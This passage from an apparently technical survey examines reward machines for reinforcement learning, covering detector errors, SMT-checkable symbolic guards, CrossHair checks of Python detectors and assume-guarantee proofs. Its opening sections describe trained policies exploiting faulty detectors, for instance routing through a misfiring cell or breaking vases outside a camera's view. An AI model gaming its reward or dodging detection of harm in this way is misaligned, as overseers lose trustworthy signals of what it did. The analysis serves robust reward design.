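Suppose the coffee detector is right in 107 of the 108 office cells, an accuracy of 99%, but wrongly fires in the remaining cell, an empty corner. If fetching and delivering real coffee takes 12 moves and the route through the corner takes 5, the returns with γ = 0.9 are 0.9¹¹ = 0.31 and 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The optimal policy for these labels therefore goes through the corner in every episode, even though a random walk would seldom reveal the fault.

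Errors that are equally likely everywhere don't steer a policy in this way. Suppose the machine is in u₁ and the office detector fires wrongly on 2% of steps, wherever the robot is. A robot that waits in a corner will eventually earn the reward, but one that walks to the office has the same chance of a false alarm at every step and is certain to succeed when it arrives, so walking is at least as good.

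This changes when moving is penalized. If each move carries a penalty of 0.02, as in the mining grid, and standing still carries no penalty, then with γ = 0.99 the value of waiting for a false alarm is about 0.67. The value of walking to an office d moves away is 0.98 × 0.9702ᵈ⁻¹. This is lower than the value of waiting when d is 14 or more, so purely random detector errors are then enough to make the robot stand still.

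A policy can also reduce penalty labels by avoiding either the harm or its detection. For example, if a detector correctly reports broken vases but only in the part of a room that a camera covers, the learner is penalized for breaking vases there but not elsewhere. If a short route leads past the vases outside the camera's view, the learner has an incentive to take it.

Li and colleagues' experiments come close to showing this behavior. The thresholded gold detector was wrong about a single cell, and the trained robot typically dug there. The car reversed through the intersection, where it couldn't see the light. But the training rewards came from the true labels, so the robot earned nothing for digging up pyrite, and the car was still penalized at home if it had crossed on red. The policies were acting on wrong estimates of their progress. If the same thresholded detector had also computed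 the reward, reversing through the intersection would have carried no penalty.

In Prob-IRM, the training reward does come from the detectors. At each step, Parac and colleagues reward the agent with the increase in its belief in success minus the increase in its belief in failure. Leaving aside discounting and the extra rewards for guidance, the total for an episode is the overall increase in belief in success minus the overall increase in belief in failure. In the three-state example above, an agent rewarded this way would receive another 0.156 by standing still for a second step.

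Even so, Parac and colleagues report that the inflated beliefs had little practical effect in their experiments. One reason may be that errors in their main sensor model occur at random rather than in fixed places, so a policy can't learn where to find them.

In a more relevant test, they replaced the random sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. A classifier gives the same answer for the same observation, so its errors can recur in the same place. The average F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Agents with the correct machine and agents with a learned one both performed suboptimally, with the learned machine only slightly behind. So the correct automaton wasn't enough to solve the task well. The results don't show how much of the shortfall came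 from agents seeking out misclassified cells and how much from ordinary mistakes.

A policy's behavior can also make detectors more reliable. In the color matching environment, the estimates were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. Thresholding and independent updating tracked the machine state poorly on episodes from a random policy, but policies trained with either method performed well. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained cars drove closer to the pillar, where the estimates were more certain. The true reward encouraged this, whereas a reward from a faulty detector would have encouraged stopping wherever the detector fired.

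A detector's error rate can be much higher or much lower under a trained policy than under a random one. A designer therefore can't tell from a test set of random-policy episodes how often the detector will be wrong once a policy has learned to maximize the detector's output.

### Does the structure limit the damage?

For tasks that consist of a sequence of steps, a reward machine generally handles detector errors better than a single success detector for the whole task would. It splits the task into narrow questions, such as "is the robot at B?", so the effect of a wrong answer is largely limited to the transitions that depend on it.

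If a robot stands still for 50 steps and each detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, a machine with one success detector gives it the reward with probability 64%. A machine that requires A, B, C and D in order uses only the detector for the next location at each step, so the robot earns the reward only after four false alarms, which happens with probability 1.8%. This machine still advances wrongly at least once in 64% of cases, but usually that only lets the robot skip one or two locations.

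The same holds for an error that a policy can learn to trigger. If the C detector fires in the wrong room, the robot still has to visit A, B and D. An engineer can also see from the label trace that C always fires in the same unexpected place, which is harder to discover from a single success score.

The protection is weaker when the machine rewards intermediate stages. In the traffic light environment, the car earns a reward of 1 for collecting the package, before bringing it home. A false package detection would be enough to earn that reward.

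The automaton's structure often does not protect safety conditions from detector errors. In the coffee machine, the guard "decoration" appears in both non-terminal states. A false decoration label ends the episode without a reward, whatever the robot has achieved. At a false-positive rate of 2% per step, this would happen in 64% of 50-step episodes. If the detector never fires, no other part of the machine can register a broken vase. The safety requirement therefore depends entirely on this one detector, as the whole task does on a "success" proposition in a one-state machine.

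The argument also assumes that the detectors fail independently. They may all depend on the same estimate of the robot's position, or on one camera. If the position estimate is off by one cell, the detectors for A, B, C and D can all be wrong at once, and requiring four of them provides little extra protection. Temporal dependency modelling relies even more on a shared component, since a single network estimates the state of the whole machine.

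Prob-IRM, by Parac and colleagues, tolerates sensor errors partly because it assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success, for example because a human supervisor judges the result. ILASP uses this information to determine which label traces the machine should accept. If the supervisor often counted deliveries without coffee as successes, the shortest machine that fits the examples might not require coffee.

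## Can the labels be restricted to a language that a solver can check?

An analyst can't tell from the guard "office" where the office is. The most direct fix is to write the condition itself on the transition, such as "4 ≤ x < 5 and 4 ≤ y < 5". The labeling function is then no longer needed, and a program can analyze the condition because it is a formula instead of a call to unknown code.

Krug and Neider built a reinforcement learning system on this idea in March 2026. Their symbolic reward machine shares its name with Zhou and Li's, but its guards are formulas over the current environment state alone. These formulas use linear real arithmetic, so they can compare sums of variables with constant coefficients and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can decide whether any values of the variables make such a formula true. Krug and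 Neider expect other logics to work too, as long as satisfiability and validity are decidable.

Their motive was mainly practical. Standard environments, such as those in the Gymnasium library, output a state and a reward but no labels, so someone has to write a labeling function before a reward machine can run on them.

### The coffee task with coordinate guards

Treat the office as a continuous floor on which cell (3,6) is the square with 3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7. With one coffee cell at (3,6), the office at (4,4), and a single decoration at, say, (6,5), the conditions are:

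- C (coffee): 3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7
- O (office): 4 ≤ x < 5 and 4 ≤ y < 5
- D (decoration): 6 ≤ x < 7 and 5 ≤ y < 6

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | D | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | C | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither C nor D | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | D | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | O | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither O nor D | u₁ | 0 |

The machine is deterministic if no position satisfies two guards of the same machine state. For C and D in u₀, the solver must show that "C and D" is unsatisfiable. It is, because C requires x < 4 and D requires 6 ≤ x. The third guard explicitly excludes both C and D, so u₀ passes the check. The original machine needed the guard "coffee and not decoration" because a label could contain both, which the coordinates rule out here.

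If someone puts a vase on the office tile and updates D to match, "O and D" becomes satisfiable, and the solver can return a position such as (4.5, 4.5) as proof. With uninterpreted propositions, the same change did not affect the automaton or any check on it.

To check completeness, the solver negates "guard 1 or guard 2 or …" and looks for a position that satisfies the result. If u₀ had only the guards C and D, the robot's starting position (4.5, 6.5) would satisfy it. Krug and Neider's learning algorithm closes such gaps automatically by adding a self-loop with the negated formula as its guard and a reward of 0. This self-loop is equivalent to an "otherwise" row, so it also hides forgotten cases.

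The definition of determinism applies only to transitions with different next states, so it allows two overlapping guards to lead to the same next state with different rewards. The reward formula in the convergence proof would then add the two rewards together. The constraints in the learning algorithm are stricter and exclude this case.

### What carries over from ordinary automata

*The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) surveys the theory behind such machines. A symbolic automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions carry predicates over a possibly infinite set of inputs. The predicate language must be closed under "and", "or" and "not", and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a predicate is satisfiable. Under these conditions, the standard results for finite automata still hold. Programs can make a symbolic automaton deterministic, intersect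 two of them, complement one, and decide whether one accepts at least one input sequence or whether two accept the same sequences. *Symbolic Automata* (2023) extends the approach to infinitely long input sequences under the same conditions, which would suit a patrol that never ends.

The equivalence check for reward machines needs only one change. The program takes one guard from each machine and uses the solver to check whether some state satisfies both, instead of feeding both machines the same labels. If such a state exists, the program compares the two rewards and moves on to the next pair of machine states. For two machines with four states each and three guards per state, this takes at most 16 × 9 = 144 solver queries.

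According to D'Antoni and Veanes, checking whether an automaton accepts anything takes time proportional to m · f(ℓ), where m is the number of transitions, ℓ is the size of the largest predicate, and f(ℓ) is the time one satisfiability check takes. Algorithms that keep combining predicates produce longer ones, so each check takes longer. Some questions about machines with outputs also become undecidable when the alphabet is symbolic. One is whether a transducer ever gives two different inputs the same output, which is decidable for finite alphabets. The reward machines above avoid this difficulty because each guard has one constant reward.

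Formulas also let a program work out which labels can occur. D'Antoni and Veanes describe how to group inputs that satisfy exactly the same predicates, by finding every satisfiable combination of predicates and negated predicates. In the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially, but the office needs only 37 queries if all eight propositions are formulas over x and y. Of these, 28 show that no two propositions can be true together, and nine show that each can be true alone and that all can be false. So exactly nine of the 256 labels can occur, which previously had to be a separate assumption about the map. This proves that the two versions of the coffee machine are interchangeable here, and a program can repeat the proof whenever the formulas change.

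The solver can prove that no position is both coffee and office. It still has no information about movement, so it can't prove that {office} never follows {coffee} directly.

### Learning the guards from rewards

Krug and Neider also use the solver to learn a machine, with an algorithm called LSRM that follows the approach of Xu and colleagues:

1. It starts with a machine that has one state and one self-loop.
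2. It trains a policy with this machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment.
3. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample and asks the solver for a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards of all stored episodes.
4. It restarts training with the new machine.

One of their tasks gives a reward of 1 for reaching the left inner office, then 2 for the right inner office, and then 10 for returning to the start. After the first reward, a one-state machine with a guard around the left office can fit everything observed. If the robot enters that office again and gets no reward, the solver tries two states, because a one-state machine would have to give both 1 and 0 for the same position.

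The solver's formula has a yes-or-no variable for every possible transition, a number for the reward of each guard in each state, and a yes-or-no variable for each machine state at each step of each counterexample. For three states and three guards, that is 27 transition variables and nine rewards. A single 500-step counterexample adds about 1,500 variables.

In one version the user supplies the possible guards, and in the other only templates whose unknown constants the solver fills in. The experiments use templates that describe either a box, which gives each state variable an interval such as 2 ≤ x < 3, or everything outside a box. Negation can keep the machine smaller, since covering the outside of a rectangle would otherwise take four rectangles. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026), which studies automata with interval guards, notes the same trade-off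 between many simple transitions and a few complicated ones.

Templates make determinism harder to guarantee. The program can test all pairs of given formulas in advance, but with unknown constants, the constraint would have to rule out both formulas being true at any position, which takes a quantifier that slows the solver down badly. Krug and Neider instead define each guard to be true when its own template is true and every other template of the same machine state is false, so two of these guards can never be true together. However, a robot standing where two learned boxes overlap then satisfies neither guard. The self-loop from the completion step gives it a reward of 0, and the designer gets no warning about the overlap.

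The convergence theorems have restrictive conditions and don't cover the versions that use neural networks. Given a correct symbolic machine, tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under its usual conditions. LSRM converges to a machine that gives the right rewards on every trajectory that has positive probability, provided that all state sequences occur infinitely often and the supplied formulas or templates can express the true guards. It also converges to an optimal policy if the state space is finite.

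The cup in the drawer shows how the template condition can fail. If the drawer is open by a distance d, the cup is inside it along the x axis when −0.005 ≤ x − d ≤ 0.405. This is a formula of linear arithmetic, but it isn't a box, because it bounds the difference between two variables. A cup at x = 0.30 with the drawer closed is inside, and so is one at x = 0.60 with the drawer open by 0.30. Any box that contains both cases also contains x = 0.60 with d = 0, where the cup is 20 cm in front of a closed drawer.

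The condition on state sequences normally fails in continuous spaces, because an exact sequence of real-valued positions has probability zero and the robot won't repeat it infinitely often. The data can only place the edge of a box somewhere between the nearest observed positions on either side.

The experiments used an office of 15 by 11 cells, a continuous version of it, and a modified Mountain Car. In the modified Mountain Car, an underpowered car must climb the right hill, return to the valley almost at rest, and then climb the left hill. At regular intervals, Krug and Neider ran the current policy 20 times for up to 500 steps. They averaged the last ten results and scaled them so that 1 is the best possible score.

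| Setting | Machine given | Machine learned by LSRM |
|---|---|---|
| Office with cells | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous office | High, below 1 | High, below 1 |
| Mountain Car | High, below 1 | High, below 1 |

In the office environment, symbolic machines supplied in advance scored the same as ordinary reward machines when both used the same random seeds. The scores must match because replacing each formula with a label turns one method into the other. Using formulas instead of labels therefore doesn't make the agent learn faster. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse, even when it received the last 100 states as input.

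With given formulas, LSRM learned machines that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards in every possible episode. For example, one machine had one fewer state, which makes no difference because the episode ends at the reward of 10. With templates in the continuous office, the learned machine gave wrong rewards in regions where both coordinates are within about 0.002 of 5 or 6, with a total area of about a millionth of a cell. These errors would barely affect a policy, but an exact equivalence check would fail, so an analyst would need to specify how much error in the boundaries is acceptable.

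All of these environments have only two state variables, so the results are weak evidence about robots with dozens. The experiments also used the solver to infer machines, so the benefit for verifying a handwritten machine follows from the theory of symbolic automata rather than from these experiments.

### Values from different steps

The guards so far are conditions on a single environment state. Some events depend on two states, such as "the robot moved more than a meter in one step" or "the battery is lower than when the robot picked up the cup".

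Some basic questions about automata become undecidable when guards can compare adjacent steps. D'Antoni and Veanes describe automata whose transitions read several inputs at once and can impose conditions such as two neighboring inputs being equal. No algorithm can decide whether two such automata are equivalent, or even whether they accept any input in common. If each condition tests only one input, the automata are no more expressive than ordinary symbolic automata, and both questions become decidable.

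Temporal logic has the same boundary. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, replace the propositions of LTLf with formulas over numbers, database entries or other data. They write ○x for the value of x at the next step. The formula

x = 0 ∧ ((○x = x + 1) U x = 42)

describes a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 until it reaches 42. Formulas like this can encode planning problems with numeric variables, which are known to be undecidable. Without ○x, however, the steps are unrelated, and Geatti and colleagues prove that ordinary propositions can replace the data formulas.

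When the theory of the data is decidable, satisfiability in the full logic is semi-decidable. A search will find a trace that satisfies the formula if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The search may therefore never finish when an analyst tries to prove that a robot can't reach a hazard, because the proof has to show that no trace satisfies the formula for reaching the hazard.

*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x starts below 0 and never increases, y starts at 1 and always increases, and the formula requires them to become equal at some point. They never can, but the original procedure keeps extending the trace forever. The paper adds a rule that cuts off such searches, and proves that with this rule the procedure always terminates for several kinds of formula, including formulas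 with no comparisons across steps, formulas whose only temporal operators are "next" and "eventually", formulas that need only a bounded amount of memory, and arithmetic formulas that, like the one in the example, only compare variables with each other or with constants.

For a reward machine, guards over a whole step (s, a, s′) therefore make some checks harder than others. A solver can still test whether two guards overlap by treating s and s′ as separate variables. Questions about whole traces are harder, because the s′ of one step is the s of the next. The battery example needs more than a guard over one step, because the pickup may have happened many steps ago. *Symbolic Register Automata* (2018) defines automata with registers that keep earlier inputs for later comparison. In the machines of Krug and Neider, only the machine state carries over between steps.

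### Distances, rotations and planners

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot that has to be within distance r of an object with the right ID and a weight below 10. The distance condition, (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², contains squares, so linear arithmetic can't express it. The paper therefore uses nonlinear real arithmetic, together with a fragment of temporal logic modulo theories in which any undecidability comes from the chosen theory. Satisfiability is decidable for polynomial constraints over the real numbers, but the known general algorithms can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If the constraints also include sines and cosines, no general algorithm exists.

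In the drawer example, the detector is linear if the cabinet's angle is fixed, because the entries of the rotation matrix are then constants. If the cabinet can turn, those entries are variables that multiply the cup's coordinates, so the detector is polynomial rather than linear.

Olivieri and colleagues object that existing methods treat the labeling function as a black box, which they say makes errors more likely and the formulas harder to interpret. They also show that writing conditions as formulas can help learning by allowing hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts by pretending that the place the agent reached was its goal. The algorithm can do this by replacing x₀ and y₀ in the formula with the position the robot reached, whereas an opaque proposition such as "at the object" contains no coordinates to replace. In their continuous control tasks, combining hindsight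 experience replay with counterfactual experiences worked better than using counterfactual experiences alone. Programmers therefore have a reason to write conditions as formulas even if they care only about learning performance.

Planners for signal temporal logic face the same choice between linear and nonlinear predicates. This logic describes requirements on real-valued signals over time, and a predicate can be f(x) > 0 for any function f. A common way to find an optimal plan introduces a variable zₜ for each predicate and time step, which must be 0 or 1, and adds two constraints:

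f(xₜ) ≤ M zₜ and f(xₜ) ≥ −M(1 − zₜ)

M is a constant larger than any absolute value f can take. If zₜ is 1, f can't be negative, and if zₜ is 0, f can't be positive. If f, the robot's equations of motion and the cost are all linear, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, and solvers for these can return a provably optimal plan. One predicate over 50 steps adds 50 binary variables. With an arbitrary f, the logic still defines which plans are correct, but this method can't compute the best one.

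A polygon can replace a circle in either setting. A regular octagon inscribed in a circle of radius r covers 90% of its area, and the midpoint of each side is 0.92r from the center. This octagon is safe for a goal, because the guard never fires outside the circle. For a hazard, the designer should draw the octagon around the circle, so that the guard fires at every position inside the circle. The octagon's corners are then 1.08r from the center, and the robot loses a little room.

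### Where the variables come from

PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, avoids external labeling functions altogether. The user writes a model with Boolean and bounded integer variables and probabilistic rules for changing them, and defines labels as expressions over those variables:

```
label "coffee" = x=3 & y=6;
label "office" = x=4 & y=4;
```

A PRISM label can't call Python or read a sensor. Since the model contains the transitions, PRISM can compute the highest probability of a delivery. The labels are correct about the model by definition, but PRISM doesn't check whether the model matches the building.

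Reinforcement learning environments often lack such variables. If the state is a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, a box guard consists of intervals for 7,056 brightness values, and no useful box corresponds to "the cup is in the drawer". Someone has to supply the cup's position first, usually with a learned vision system. The solver can then analyze the guard, but it has no information about how the vision system computed the guard's inputs.

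If the designer knows how far off the position estimate can be, the solver can account for the error. Suppose each estimated coordinate is within 0.2 of the true one. If the coffee guard requires an estimate of 3.2 ≤ x < 3.8, the true x must be between 3 and 4. For the decoration, the designer should widen the interval to 5.8 ≤ x < 7.2, so that the guard fires whenever the true x is between 6 and 7. A solver can prove both statements, which it couldn't do for an opaque detector. But the bound of 0.2 is an assumption, and a vision system that sometimes mistakes a bowl for the cup doesn't satisfy it.

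The solver's real numbers also differ from the numbers in a running program. In real arithmetic, "x < 4 or x ≥ 4" is always true. In Python it is false when x is NaN, so a machine that passes the completeness check can still have no transition for a lost object. Some solvers support floating-point arithmetic, including NaN, and would find this gap, but the check usually takes more computation.

The grounding problem also remains. A reader can see from the formula 3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7 that "coffee" refers to a place, but no guard can test what is in the cup if the state has no variable for its contents.

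### Guards about objects

First-order reward machines make guards more expressive in another way, by letting them quantify over objects. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid with numbered, colored checkpoints. One guard can require "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint", written ∀X.yellow(X) and ∃X.blue(X). An ordinary reward machine has to list the checkpoints individually, and for "all" it needs extra states for the different orders in which the agent can visit them.

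Ardon and colleagues' method learned the correct machine for a task that requires any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and then the goal, while a method for learning ordinary reward machines timed out. A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints could also be reused on grids with four and six, where agents learned much faster than from scratch.

The guard "all yellow checkpoints" usually takes many steps to satisfy, so the machine keeps a list of everything observed since it entered its current state. The environment state and machine state together are then no longer enough to make the process Markovian. Ardon and colleagues restore the Markov property by giving the agent one extra yes-or-no input for each checkpoint that the guard requires.

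The guards contain more information than ordinary propositions. From "checkpoint 4 is blue" a program can conclude "some checkpoint is blue" without reading any detector code. To guarantee determinism, the learning method requires that one of two competing guards contain a condition and the other contain its negation. But a labeling function still supplies the basic facts, such as blue(4). Nothing in the machine defines "blue" or "at checkpoint 4", so a solver can't tell whether the lava and the goal can share a cell. Krug and Neider add that a user who wants a guard for a range of x must choose the interval in advance and write a detector for it.

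Quantifiers also add a new way for a dead detector to cause errors. The learning method builds its list of objects from the observed traces, so if the detector for one yellow checkpoint never fires, that checkpoint never enters the list, and "all yellow checkpoints" becomes easier to satisfy.

### Will users ask for a function call?

How well a task fits a solver's language depends largely on the kind of detector it needs:

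| Kind of detector | As a guard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | One box per listed cell | Keeping the formula in step with the map |
| Threshold on a state variable | One comparison | The unit, the sign and the constant |
| Geometric test | Linear for boxes, polynomial for distances | Higher solver cost for polynomials |
| Query of simulator state | A comparison, if the state includes the result | How the simulator computed it |
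| Code with memory | Extra machine states or stored values | Undecidability in general for stored numbers |
| Learned classifier | No short formula over pixels | The classifier itself |

Labels written in a language that a solver can check work well for navigation, driving on a mapped road and industrial processes with named sensor readings. They mostly don't work for household robots with cameras, or for tasks that depend on text or on what a person wants.

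Users whose events don't fit the restricted language will probably ask for a function call, which the more general languages already allow in some form. TLTL and signal temporal logic allow any function inside a comparison, and temporal logic modulo theories allows custom predicates for a particular domain. Labeling functions also remain in use. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, defines its tasks through a function from states to sets of propositions.

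An SMT solver can still reason about a guard that contains a function call if the function is treated as uninterpreted, meaning the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. If the delivery guard is "4 ≤ x < 5 and 4 ≤ y < 5 and holding_cup(image)", the solver can prove that it never overlaps with a decoration at (6,5), whatever `holding_cup` returns. The analyst loses only the conclusions that depend on that return value. This is better than an opaque "success" proposition, which hides the location too.

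A ban on function calls in the label language can be easy to get around. The programmer of the environment can compute `in_drawer` in Python, add it to the state as a variable with the value 0 or 1, and write the guard `in_drawer ≥ 1`. This guard is valid linear arithmetic and passes every check on the guards. The detector code has moved into the environment, where a reviewer of the reward may not look for it. It might therefore be safer to allow function calls and require the designer to declare each one, because the declarations would list everything that the solver does not check.

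## Can detector code be verified or tested on its own?

Suppose the detectors stay in Python. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property, if the property concerns the program's behavior and holds for some programs but not others. "This detector can fire" is such a property, and a three-line detector shows why no algorithm can decide it:

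```python
def office(position):
    run(program, data)
    return position == (4, 4)
```

This detector can fire only if `program` eventually finishes when it runs on `data`. An algorithm that could tell, for every detector, whether it can fire would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about the handful of short detectors an analyst usually has. The analyst can also set a time limit. If a detector counts as broken when it takes longer than a second, the analyst can run it on all 1,296 possible steps of the slippery office grid in under 22 minutes and know its behavior completely.

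The cup's position consists of three 64-bit numbers, which have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations, too many to test one by one. But the first version of `in_drawer` makes only six comparisons and stops at the first that fails, so it has seven possible paths, one for each comparison that can fail and one where all six hold. A solver can treat each path as a formula that covers all the inputs that follow it. In general, a loop-free function with n yes-or-no branches has at most 2ⁿ paths.

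Loop-free code can still be too hard for a solver. For example, a detector that fires when x³ + y³ = z³ for positive integers has only one branch and never fires, but proving this requires the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem. Event detectors mostly compare positions with constants, which is easier for a solver to handle.

### A threshold detector in CrossHair

CrossHair, an open-source tool by Phillip Schanely, applies this idea to ordinary Python functions. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, the tool calls a function with objects that behave like integers or strings but hold expressions for Z3, an SMT solver. When the code reaches an `if`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether the conditions so far allow only one branch. If they allow both, it picks one at random, adds the matching condition, and can pick the other on a later run.

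The programmer writes down what the function should do. In this example, the detector should fire when a hazard is closer than 100 mm:

```python
def too_close(distance_mm: int) -> bool:
    """
    post: __return__ == (distance_mm < 100)
    """
    if distance_mm > 100:
        return False
    return True
```

On the path where the distance is above 100, the function returns false and the condition after `post` holds. On the other path it returns true, and Z3 searches for a distance that is at most 100 but not below 100. The only such distance is 100, which CrossHair can report as a counterexample. A random test with distances from 0 to 5,000 mm would hit that value about once in 5,000 tries.

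After the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, neither path has a counterexample. CrossHair has then checked every path and can report "Confirmed over all paths", which covers every integer. It would give the same result if the sensor reported centimeters, in which case the detector would fire at anything closer than a meter.

This specification nearly repeats the code, so checking against it can catch only careless mistakes. A condition that relates two detectors is often more useful, such as requiring that the coffee detector never fire at a position where the office detector does.

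### Where the symbols run out

Many detectors get their input from a physics engine, which is typically compiled C or C++ code. CrossHair generally has to replace a symbolic value with a concrete one before passing it to such code, and from then on it tests only individual values. CrossHair also executes the function it is checking. Its *Limitations* warns that the tool may call the function with any arguments, and that its protection against disk and network access doesn't stop C modules. It is therefore unsafe to use on a detector that can move a real robot arm.

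The programmer can partly avoid this problem by splitting the detector into two functions. The first reads a distance from the simulator, and the second is a pure function that compares the distance with a threshold, which CrossHair can check. The `get_events()` methods described earlier need to be split the same way because they take no arguments. According to CrossHair's list of exceptions, last edited in 2022, a confirmation can be wrong if the function reads a changing global variable, a clock or a random number. CrossHair also assumes that the function terminates.

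Floating-point numbers are a more serious limit. Since July 2024, CrossHair has tried NaN and infinity as inputs, so a contract stating that `knife_out` is always the opposite of `in_drawer` would probably expose their disagreement about a lost object. Proving that no counterexample exists is harder. CrossHair used to treat floating-point numbers as real numbers and never confirmed a contract that involved them. Version 0.0.72 added exact floating-point reasoning in September 2024, but CrossHair's *Changelog* calls it "often slow or impossibly slow". The drawer detector also uses NumPy, which is largely written in C, so the programmer would have to write out the matrix product by hand or, better, measure everything in whole tenths of a millimeter.

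A learned detector lacks a specification to verify it against. Even if a solver could handle the network's arithmetic, the line after `post` would have to define which images show a cup.

CrossHair can also be wrong because of its own bugs. Version 0.0.111, released in September 2026, fixed an error in comparing certain arrays that, according to the changelog, had been "silently confirming contracts that had counterexamples". Schanely (2026) still lists *crosshair-tool 0.0.112* as alpha software, and the maintainers say they prioritize finding counterexamples over verification. A confirmation from CrossHair is therefore strong evidence that a short integer function meets its contract, but not a proof.

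### Listing what the automaton proof assumes

A proof about the automaton usually needs only a few facts about the labels, and rarely a full specification of every detector. Assume-guarantee reasoning states these facts as an explicit assumption A. The analyst proves that the automaton has the desired property on every label trace that satisfies A, then shows separately that the environment and its detectors produce only such traces. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) attributes the method to a long tradition of verifying safety-critical software part by part.

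Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors, which amounts to assuming every such fact at once. A list shows which ones a particular proof uses and what it would take to support them:

| Assumption | Proof | Test | Monitor at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels contain only known propositions | Easy for short code | Easy | One line of code |
| The robot is never at coffee and the office at once | From the two detectors | Try positions near the boundaries | Check each label |
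| The drawer opens only after it is unlocked | Needs a model of the lock | Pull on the locked drawer | Remember whether "unlocked" has occurred |
| Every broken decoration produces a label | Needs a state variable that records breakage | Break some on purpose | Needs a second sensor |

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a tool that evaluates at every step whether the execution so far satisfies a specification. The first three monitors in the table need only the labels, but the last needs independent information about the room, because if the detector misses a breakage, the label trace looks the same as if nothing had broken.

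### The locked drawer, from assumption to conclusion

Suppose a robot has to open a locked medicine drawer with a key. The reward machine has one waiting state and gives a reward of 1 the first time a label contains "open". Its designer left the key out of the machine because the drawer can't open without it. The requirement is that the robot receives the reward only if "unlocked" occurred at an earlier step.

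The automaton alone doesn't satisfy this, because it assigns a reward of 1 to the one-label trace {open}. The missing assumption A is that "open" never occurs until "unlocked" has occurred.

1. The analyst runs the machine alongside a flag that records whether an earlier label contained "unlocked". At the start, the machine is waiting and the flag is off.
2. While the flag is off, A excludes every label that contains "open". The machine keeps waiting and pays nothing.
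3. The flag turns on only after a label with "unlocked". Every reward therefore comes after such a label, which proves the requirement for all traces that satisfy A.
4. To support A, the analyst looks at the detectors. "Unlocked" returns the simulator's latch variable, and "open" tests whether the drawer has moved more than 5 mm. CrossHair can check the second test if the distance is an integer.
5. What remains is a claim about the simulated lock: the drawer moves no more than 5 mm until a step after the latch has released. The detector code contains no information about that, so the analyst tests it by having the robot pull on the locked drawer with full force.

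If play in the latch lets the drawer move 7 mm, A is false, and a robot can earn the reward by tugging on the drawer. Raising the threshold to 20 mm would fix this, and the analyst would then repeat steps 4 and 5 with the new value.

A different robot might pull harder than the one in the test, so the designer may also want a monitor that keeps the flag from step 1 and withholds the reward if "open" arrives while the flag is off. Together, the machine and the monitor satisfy the requirement for every labeling function L, because the assumption is now part of the automaton. The monitor needs one extra bit of memory and seems worth adding whenever the assumption is easy to check.

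The result is still about labels, so to conclude that the robot used the key, the analyst must also assume that "unlocked" never fires falsely. The monitor can't check this, since a false "unlocked" followed by "open" looks like a normal episode. A missed "unlocked" can only make the robot miss a reward.

### Which errors a requirement tolerates

A designer can work out from the formula which kind of error matters for each proposition. The designer rewrites every "if a then b" as "not a, or b", then moves every "not" inward until it applies only to single propositions. The remaining operators are "and", "or" and the temporal operators. All of them are monotone, which means that if a part of the formula becomes true at more steps, the whole can't change from true to false.

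Now compare the reported label trace with the trace that perfect detectors would have produced. Suppose the reported trace satisfies the formula.

- If a proposition appears only with "not" in front of it, its detector must never miss an event. Whenever the reported label says the hazard is absent, it really is absent, so each "not hazard" that was true in the report is also true in fact.
- If a proposition appears only without "not", its detector must never raise a false alarm. Each "goal reached" in the report is then true in fact.

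If all the detectors meet these conditions, the perfect trace also satisfies the formula. For the coffee task, G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ X F office), the conditions are the same as before, so the decoration detector must not miss a decoration, and the coffee and office detectors must not fire when their events haven't occurred. False detections of decorations and missed detections of coffee or the office don't invalidate the guarantee.

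A detector for broken decorations that always fires never misses a breakage, but its false alarms prevent any robot from earning a reward. False alarms can also break a different requirement. If a car brakes hard whenever its detector reports a pedestrian, false alarms don't violate "never hit a pedestrian" but may violate "never stop suddenly on the highway".

The rule gives no such freedom when one proposition plays both roles. Suppose the robot with the medicine drawer must give a patient exactly one dose:

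F dose ∧ G (dose → ¬X F dose)

The first part requires at least one dose, and the second forbids any dose after the first. If the robot gives two doses and the detector misses one, the reported trace satisfies the formula even though the patient has had too much. The reported trace also satisfies the formula if the robot gives no dose and the detector fires once by mistake.

A designer can often repair this by using two detectors for the same event. A strict one, "surely a dose", fires only on clear evidence, and a lenient one, "possibly a dose", fires on any sign of one:

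F surely_dose ∧ G (possibly_dose → ¬X F possibly_dose)

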